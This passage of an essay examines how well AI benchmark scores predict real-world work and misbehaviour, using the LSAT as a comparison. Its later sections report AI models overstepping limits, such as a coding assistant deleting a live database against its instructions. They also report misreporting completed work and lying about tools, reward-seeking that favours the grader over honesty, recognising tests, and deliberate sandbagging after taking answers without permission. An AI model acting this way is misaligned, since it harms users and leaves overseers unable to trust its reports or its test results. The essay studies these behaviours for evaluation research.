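A benchmark that tests requirements one at a time would show steady progress from 80 to 90 percent while clients were still rejecting nearly everything. Most of the gains at work would come with the last few points on the benchmark. The benchmark would put these four models in the right order, although its linear correlation with results at work would be 0.89. Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, so the table explains the shape of the rise but can't be used to forecast it.

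METR's code review data allow a rough estimate of the delay. Across the five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the automated pass rate rose by about 28 points a year. Maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose by about 18 or 19 points a year, roughly 10 fewer. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to make up the 24-point difference. METR considers the difference in trends weak evidence, and the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the analysis includes only the best models of their time. The statistical uncertainty in the difference in trends alone means the delay could be anywhere from ten months to three years.

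Results from people working with AI also favour the second reading, though less firmly. METR measured a slowdown among developers using AI, then found a probable speed-up within a year. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days people contributed, they produced work that three AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody has checked those estimates by timing a person doing the same work by hand.

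Surveys show the largest gains but deserve the least weight. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because AI makes it easy to do quick jobs that weren't worth doing before. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group.

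On balance, the second reading fits self-contained projects better, because finished work there has risen quickly along with benchmark scores. The first fits work that depends on other people's time or understanding, such as a reviewer's or a patient's, because a better model may not increase either. METR's code review offers a way to test the two readings. If real results merely lag behind scores, maintainers should now accept most of the test-passing changes that the 2026 models write. If they still reject about half, higher scores on the automated tests have not brought better code by the maintainers' standards.

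## Predicting how often a released model fails or misbehaves

The trials and reviews of real work mostly measured how well AI does on average. A shop that lets an AI agent handle refunds also needs to know how often the agent will get one wrong and whether it will ever do something nobody asked for. A benchmark's success rate doesn't directly measure either of these.

### Capability, reliability and propensity

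Capability is whether a system can do a task at all, and reliability is whether it does the task every time. Earlier sections used "reliability" to mean how repeatable test scores are. Propensity is what the system tends to do when it has a choice, including when its instructions don't cover the situation or nobody is watching. The refund agent is capable if it can look up an order and refund the right amount, and reliable if it does this for the thousandth customer as well as the first. It has a bad propensity if it tells customers it has checked an order when it hasn't.

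According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests are meant to measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not its specific capabilities.

A capability score sets some limits on how a model can behave. A model that can't write working malware won't write any for a criminal, whatever its tendencies, and an agent that succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts can't succeed every time on more than 60 percent of tasks. Within those limits, the score is little help in predicting how often a model will fail or misbehave. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. A test of the assistant's ability to manage a database would not have shown whether it would follow an instruction to leave one alone.

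### Ten successes in a row

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The agent would have to succeed in about 99 percent of its attempts to have a 90 percent chance of ten in a row.

Attempts at the same task are often not independent, because some tasks may be easy for an agent and others impossible. These three invented agents all have an average success rate of 90 percent.

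| Agent | Success rate by task | Ten successes in a row on one task | Success on ten different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 35% | 35% |
| B | 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 55% | 35% |
| C | 100% on nine-tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 35% |

If we pick ten tasks at random, all three agents have the same 35 percent chance of completing all ten. But a shop could get almost perfect results from agent C by finding out which refunds it can't handle and sending those to a person. The shop couldn't do this with agent A, which might fail on any task. An ordinary benchmark, which runs each task once, gives all three agents the same score.

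The steps of a single job can also depend on one another. An early mistake may cause later steps to fail, so that failures cluster in a few runs and more runs finish without any. If each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance of a perfect run could in principle be anything from zero to 90 percent.

To measure consistency, researchers have to repeat the same tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the usual score for this, pass^k. In their benchmark an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and uses software tools to change a database, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. If the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then

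pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. The ratio is the share of all possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54 percent. A similar-looking score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the k attempts works, and here pass@2 would be 96 percent. That suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that runs. A customer gets only one answer, and the shop needs that answer to be right for every customer, so pass^k suits them better.

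OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 percent. If it had a 50 percent chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would be only 0.4 percent. Even a result of 20 percent would therefore mean that it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Researchers were still using the score in 2026, for instance in *CAST*, a paper on training agents to use tools.

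### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five attempts per task. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked the models how confident they were in their results.

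Accuracy rose quickly over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a user rephrased the same request. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did. But on GAIA, they were no better at identifying their wrong answers, which users need to know when deciding what to check.

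Part of the slow rise comes from how the score is calculated. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. If an agent improves from 5 to 50 percent on a hard task, its consistency drops from 0.81 to 0, although users would prefer the improved agent. Consistency of outcome makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so this can't explain much. But another two-ninths measures how well agents cope with failing tools and changed formats, and most models were already near the maximum on both. The overall score therefore had less room to rise than accuracy did.

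The stronger evidence is that even the newest models in the study often failed tasks they had solved on another run, with sampling randomness set to zero where the settings allowed it. The study did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and it used only one software set-up per benchmark, so current agents may be more consistent. How consistent an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

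A highly reliable agent can still tend to misbehave. For example, an agent that overcharged every customer by the same amount would be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues keep harmful actions out of their overall score because an average could hide rare disasters.

### Failures too rare for a test to catch

The 3 ÷ n limit used for the law firm's contracts also applies here. A model that handles a million conversations a day and passes 1,000 representative tests without a failure could still fail 3,000 times a day. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same rule to 100,000 conversations, which have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs about 3 times in 100,000.

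The tests also have to cover different situations. Running 100 prompts ten times each produces 1,000 answers but samples only 100 prompts. If one prompt in 100 always makes the model fail, a random set of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no such prompt, however many times the tester runs the set.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this limit in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring how close a model comes to failing. Their method has five steps.

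1. Take a sample of prompts, say 1,000. For each one, estimate p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This means either asking many times or calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. The highest marks the top 1 in 1,000 prompts, and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
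4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 and turn the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. The largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the relation in step 4 is a straight line.

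| Number of prompts | Worst prompt's chance of producing the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

If we write the chances as powers of ten, the exponent shrinks by a third at each step, from 6 to 4, 2.7 and 1.8. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Harm can also come from many prompts that are each only slightly risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, asking each one once gives a 63 percent chance of at least one dangerous answer.

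Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler method based on the whole sample underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

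The remaining forecasts must have been very wrong. The average error across settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in the good 72 percent had been off by a factor of ten, the others would have had to miss by a typical factor of about 3,000 to produce that average. Most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors were below 0.02, but small probabilities matter when a model answers billions of requests.

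The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues had a language model write both. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and users find new uses for a new model. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, a much smaller increase than going from a test set to billions of requests.

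### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The most direct way to get realistic test prompts is to take them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data. The researchers removed identifying details, deleted the old model's last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

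The table shows GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 kinds. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
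| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it predicted that the model would make up facts half as often, and the model did so more often. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5 times, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

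Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the predictions explained 83 percent of the variance. This isn't comparable to the LSAT's 14 percent, because each forecast is for one kind of misbehaviour, and some kinds are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates for all 20 kinds give a correlation of 0.88. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

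That assumption was also hard to beat on other measures. The replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but on the scoring rule Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, it was no better overall (p = 0.66). They stress that it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly for rates that change a lot, and nobody knows before release which ones will.

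The replay was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, which last year's rates can't predict. Across three releases, it got the direction right for 12 of the 13 large changes in rates of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. OpenAI's usual safety test, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right, about as many as guessing would. Thirteen is a small sample, and the gap is narrower across all 27 changes, where the replay got 20 right and the safety test 16. Still, there is little other evidence on whether a standard safety test predicts behaviour in use.

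Most of the largest errors seem to have come from the simulation rather than from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues tested this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, but this one didn't for the kinds of misbehavior it had predicted worst. They estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and they have since fixed one mismatch, which is encouraging for later versions. But calculator hacking tripled in GPT-5.4, and someone using this version of the method to decide whether the model was ready would have expected it to nearly disappear.

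The researchers made some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release. They registered a set on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already public but they had not yet looked at the outcomes. The same grader also produced both the forecasts and the observed rates. If it overlooks a kind of deception in both, the two figures will agree despite the error.

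A capability benchmark can't produce a table like this one. It gives no rate per 100,000 replies to check later, and it covers only tasks its designers thought of. When Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search through replayed replies, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. That is only one case, and the behaviour is fairly common. Like any other sample, a replay can miss rare failures, so it is better for comparing releases than for limiting their worst failures. OpenAI says it can't measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of turning up in a replay of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion.

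### Public conversations, agents and other laboratories

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, according to Williams and colleagues, who report the same experiment for three models. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9 percent of the time, about as often as the LSAT picks the better of two Penn students.

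For misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or finished tasks, predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large as for other kinds of misbehaviour. This is probably because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 11 models from four laboratories by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. This ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Neither ranking measures what happened when people used the models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may partly reflect a general factor, because common faults such as made-up facts lower a model's score on each. If so, the high correlation provides little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

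Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. An unreleased model can't safely rerun commands on a live system, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses. A convincing session doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, but the rates from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself were close to the real ones.

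Anthropic has worked on the same problem, and in March 2026 it described a "realism win rate" on its Alignment Science Blog, which measures how hard it is to tell Petri's conversations from real use. In a series of case studies, Anthropic's researchers wrote scenarios in which an agent's failure could do harm, ran models through them and reported the clearest cases of bad behaviour. These cases show that a model can misbehave in a certain way but not how often it will, because the researchers looked for scenarios that would go wrong. In an assessment of several security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviour before release.

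Developers can also build tests from incidents. After a long-running model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI paused it and built evaluations from the failures. OpenAI reports that improving on those evaluations led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. Most benchmarks lack this kind of link between score and outcome. But OpenAI also added monitoring of the model's actions, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the test scores would have predicted.

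## What changes when the test-taker can be tuned to the test

When a developer works to raise a model's score on a test, the ability the test is meant to measure may improve as much as the score, less, or not at all. Tuning to the test means any training, selection or adjustment that raises the score more than the ability. People tune to tests too. Candidates have prepared for the LSAT for almost 80 years, yet it still predicts law school grades about as well as it ever did.

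### Coaching and retaking the LSAT

Khan Academy, an education website, offers free LSAT practice. *LSAT Takers and Khan Academy Preparation* (Dustman, Camilli and Gallagher, 2021) matched the site's records of practice time with LSAT scores. Candidates who practised for 47 hours scored 4.3 points (0.40 of a standard deviation) higher on average than those who practised for 26 minutes, after allowing for college grades, age and whether the candidate had received a federal grant for low-income students. Eleven hours of practice were associated with 2.9 extra points, and the next 36 hours with only 1.4 more.

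The study was not randomized, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who practises for 47 hours. LSAC's *LSAT Test Preparation* reports higher scores among people who used commercial test-preparation schools, but lower scores among people who used the sample questions on LSAC's website. Sample questions are unlikely to make anyone reason worse, so people who choose different preparation methods probably differ to begin with.

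Practice may also improve reasoning, in which case the extra points aren't tuning. Even if they were all tuning, they would make the LSAT only slightly less predictive. Practice time had a correlation of 0.19 with LSAT scores, so it accounts for less than 4 percent of their variance. Removing that much irrelevant variation would raise the LSAT's correlation with first-year grades from 0.42 to about 0.43. Paid courses may have larger effects, which this study could not measure. Coaching is a more serious problem for fairness, as Guinier argued.

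In the 2024–25 testing year, 49.1 percent of test-takers had taken the LSAT more than once, up from 41.4 percent in 2018–19 (Kelly and Morgan, 2026, *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns*). Scores rose by an average of 2.39 points on the second attempt and another 2.03 on the third. Some of this gain is probably luck, because people who had a bad day have more reason to retake the test, and their next score will tend to be higher even if they have learned nothing.

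Luck also explains why a candidate's highest score predicts slightly worse than their average. With a reliability of 0.90, a single LSAT score has a typical error of about 3.5 points. If someone takes the test twice and their ability doesn't change, the higher score will on average be about two points above their true level, and the highest of five scores will be about four points above it. A school that compares highest scores therefore favors people who take the test more times. LSAC studied repeat test-takers at 183 law schools and found that their average score predicted first-year grades better than their first, latest or highest score.

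LSAC limits how much candidates can gain by retaking the test. Under its *Limits on Repeating the Test*, nobody may take the LSAT more than seven times in a lifetime, or more than five times since July 2021. Cancelled scores count towards both limits. The questions also change, so candidates can practise the type of question but gain little by memorising old answers. LSAC adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between versions, which is called equating. If one version is slightly harder, fewer correct answers earn the same score on the 120–180 scale.

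The system depends on keeping new questions secret and knowing who is answering them. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports that LSAC returned to in-person testing in August 2026 after a scandal over cheating services in mainland China. Before the change, about 40 percent of test-takers tested remotely, but they accounted for most of the scores that LSAC put on hold, according to Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*.

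Many AI benchmarks have none of these protections. The questions are public and stay the same for years, and developers can run them as often as they like. Equating would be easier for models than for people, because a tester could run the same models on the old and new questions, and the first test wouldn't affect a model's answers on the second unless its developer updated it in between. Keeping the questions secret is harder, because when a model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there.

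### How tuning weakens a correlation

Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of a model's ability and a tuning gain. Ability correlates at 0.80 with success in deployment. The tuning gain varies as much between models as ability does, but is unrelated to ability or success. Tuning then doubles the variance of the scores without adding any information about which models will succeed. The score's correlation with success drops to 0.80 ÷ √2, or 0.57, and the share of the variance in success that it explains falls from 64 to 32 percent.

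In general, if k is the variance of the tuning gain divided by the variance of ability,

correlation of score with success = correlation of ability with success ÷ √(1 + k).

| k | Correlation with success | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 13% |

The effect of tuning depends on how much the gain varies between developers and on which developers tune harder. If every developer's tuning added 15 points, the correlation would stay at 0.80 and the ranking would not change. If k is 1 and the developers of weaker models tune harder, so that ability and tuning have a correlation of −0.5, the score's correlation with success falls to 0.40. If the developers of stronger models tune harder, so that ability and tuning have a correlation of +0.5, the score's correlation with success falls only to 0.69.

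Tuning reduces a score's predictive value most when a buyer compares models of similar ability. Suppose the leading models' abilities are half as spread out as those of all models, but their gains from tuning vary just as much. The score would then explain 6 percent of the variance in their success, compared with 31 percent without tuning.

This also shows why a correlation can weaken once people start to rely on it. When a benchmark is new and nobody has trained for it, k may be close to zero. Suppose researchers measure a correlation of 0.80, buyers start choosing models by their scores, and some developers respond by tuning more than others. The correlation could drop to 0.57 even if the questions, the work and the models' abilities stayed the same. The researchers could not have predicted the drop from their original data. This problem, in which a measure stops being a good one once it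 becomes a target, is usually called Goodhart's law.

The LSAT's correlations are safer to rely on because they already include the effects of coaching. The students in the 1947 trial had already got into law school, but since then LSAC has mostly studied people who had every reason to prepare. LSAC also measures the correlations again every year. Retaking has become more common since 2018, but the correlation in LSAC's 2025 study was slightly higher than in the 2018 one.

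### Questions and answers in the training data

The simplest kind of tuning is contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data. A developer can do this by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark that METR's maintainers reviewed. The original fixes for the benchmark's 500 problems are online, along with discussions and release notes.

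OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution, and up to 15 turns to elicit details of them from the other model. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this from little more than the task's ID.

A model may contain this information without using it on the test, but OpenAI found a case where it clearly helped. The automated grader for one problem required a setting that the problem's description never mentioned. According to GPT-5.2's written reasoning, the project had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1, and the grader's hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A programmer who knew only the description would probably have failed.

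OpenAI's other figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Its engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Those 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Most had tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features nobody had asked for. If all 82 are practically impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score no more than about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points the record had risen in the previous six months. Contamination could have produced that rise, but these figures don't prove it did, because some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench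 Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination, and then withdrew the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged 34.1 percent to be broken, including 9.4 percent of the benchmark where the main fault was that the tests were too easy to pass. The remaining 25 percent or so had other faults, such as missing requirements. The best model failed fewer than 20 percent of all the tasks, so it must have passed some of these. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have seen the answers.

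The best way to measure the effect of contamination is to write new questions in the same way as the old ones and compare the scores. The rebuilt ImageNet came close to this. Models scored lower on it but stayed in the same order, as we would expect if they had all gained about equally from working with the old pictures. But the new pictures may also have been harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate contamination.

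Developers can also search their training data for benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark questions, looking for identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) searched about six million examples. Both papers checked data used in a late stage of training. The earlier stage uses far more text, and an answer can appear there in another form, as the setting in the release notes did.

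### Practice on the type of task

*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* also distinguishes contamination from training on related tasks. Training on related tasks is closer to LSAT practice, and a developer can do it with thousands of multiple-choice questions without including any from the benchmark. To adjust for such differences in preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed train-before-test, in which the tester gives every model the same practice before measuring it. Wang and Heckel (2026) report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that this work found that apparent gaps between newer and older models disappeared after equal practice.

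Wang and Heckel developed a version that doesn't need a separate set of practice questions. The model first trains on one question with its correct answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's other questions many times without ever seeing the correct answers, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. To check that the model wasn't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained it on half of them and tested it on the rest, and got almost the same results.

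They used the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized for mathematics, and on versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the published results, the improved versions led the original by an average of 27 percentage points. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared. In a wider group of models, practice also made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks more similar, as we would expect if unequal familiarity had been distorting them.

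The 27 points still matter to a buyer, because most users don't train a model before each job. If the job looks like the benchmark, a model that already knows the format will do better. The 27 points are misleading when the job has a different format, or when someone treats them as evidence of better reasoning. The extra practice could also have taught the original model to reason better, in which case the two groups ended up equal for a different reason. And not all of the improvement disappeared, since a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept its lead.

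Unfamiliarity with a test can also make a score too low. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, models without special training did poorly at first but were about as accurate as human doctors after practice. A hospital that relied on the first score might have rejected a useful system.

Practice sometimes makes very little difference. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents to check whether unfamiliarity with the format was lowering their scores. Scores rose significantly on one general benchmark but fell slightly on others, apparently because the models had already seen enough multiple-choice questions. In *Task Contamination* (2023), by contrast, two early chatbots improved on tasks that had more than one example in their training data. Similarly, in the LSAT figures, the first hours of practice were associated with much larger gains than later hours. If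 leading developers all give their models plenty of practice, the remaining differences in familiarity may be small. That is more likely for multiple-choice questions than for a new kind of agent task, because some developers will have started working on the new task earlier than others.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can raise its score on a benchmark without training on it, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, users choose the better of two anonymous answers to their question, and their votes determine the models' ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test versions privately and keep the weaker scores secret. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

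This is the same problem as using an applicant's highest LSAT score, but with many more attempts. If the 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical error of 10 points, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, three private versions at a time, which would reduce that excess to about 8 points. They also want the leaderboard to publish every score.

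Real versions differ in quality, so a sensible developer tests several before choosing one, and some of the winner's lead will be genuine. Users benefit from that genuine part only if they get the version that won, and Singh and colleagues point out that the version on sale can differ from the one on the leaderboard.

Companies that appear often on the leaderboard also collect more of its questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared less than a third. Such unequal access makes a ranking unreliable. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Because the questions come from real users, part of that gain might carry over to ordinary use,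 but the experiment doesn't show how much. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

### Models that follow the grader

Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. When the two agree, the model gets the same score either way.

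Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows the grader or ignores it. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The two copies should behave differently if the model follows the grader, whereas documents about the grader should make little difference to a model that ignores it.

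The researchers tested versions saved at different stages while OpenAI was training its o3 model.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also moved towards the grader's supposed preferences during training, while its response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The study shows that the cause of good behaviour can change during training in a way that an ordinary test would miss, but it doesn't show how much any benchmark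 score is inflated.

The LSAT's multiple-choice questions leave little room for this, because each has one correct answer and candidates can't argue for another. Benchmarks graded by another AI model are more exposed, because a model could learn to write answers that look right to the grader. GPT-5.5 did this, in effect, when it submitted fake renderings on the Remote Labor Index.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models identified the experiment as a test and chose the answer they expected an evaluator to approve. The researchers selected these examples and don't report how often this happens.

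Every law school applicant knows that the LSAT is a test, but this does no harm because knowing it doesn't help them reason better. Recognising a test matters more when the test measures how a model chooses to behave. Suppose model A misbehaves in 2 percent of real conversations and model B in 1 percent, and neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. If A recognises 80 percent of tests and B recognises 20 percent, their measured rates will be 0.4 and 0.8 percent. A would look twice as safe as B, although it misbehaves twice as often in real conversations. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, should reduce this problem because it gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

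A model can also lower its own score on purpose. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

### Thousands of copies with the same faults

When a law school admits 200 students, its errors in predicting their grades largely cancel out. But if a company runs 200 copies of one AI model, and the model is worse at the work than the company predicted from its benchmark score, all 200 copies are worse by the same amount.

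With Penn's correlation of 0.37, the typical error in predicting the average grade of 200 students was 0.07 standard deviations. The company's typical error in predicting its model's overall performance stays at 0.93, the same as for a single student, however many copies it runs. To get its error down to 0.07, the company would need a benchmark with a correlation of about 0.998.

The expected benefit of choosing a higher scorer is the same in both cases, but the risk is different. Using models from several developers would spread the risk only if they made different mistakes, and they often don't. In *RehearsalBench*, models from every developer made the same large error about voice agents. Shared faults also make accidents larger. One lawyer who misunderstands a new tax rule spoils a few dozen returns, but a model that misunderstands it could spoil every return the firm files that week.

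Developers also change their models after testing. The rate at which ChatGPT lied about its tools, for example, roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Lawyers change over their careers too, but a firm's lawyers don't all change overnight. A benchmark score applies only to the version and settings tested, so a company needs to keep using that version or test again after each update.

However, copying has a great advantage for testing. Whatever a company learns from one copy applies to all of them, and once the developer has fixed a fault, it can apply the fix to every copy.

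### Trying a model on the actual job

A company can test an AI model many times on something close to the real work, while a law school can't have an applicant take the first year ten times to see how they will do. The law firm that wants to review contracts could collect 300 old ones whose problems it already knows, run several models on all of them, and compare the results within days. It could run each contract ten times to see which mistakes happen every time and which happen at random. Earlier runs won't affect later ones if the model can't save anything between them.

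Such a trial avoids many of the problems with benchmarks. It uses the firm's own work, so the firm doesn't have to infer the quality of contract reviews from a test of science questions. The contracts are private, so developers have probably not trained on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for a test score to show how a model will do on new cases: the test cases are independent of the model, they are independent samples from the same source as the new cases, and there are enough of them. A random sample of a firm's own past work comes closer to meeting the first two than almost any public benchmark.

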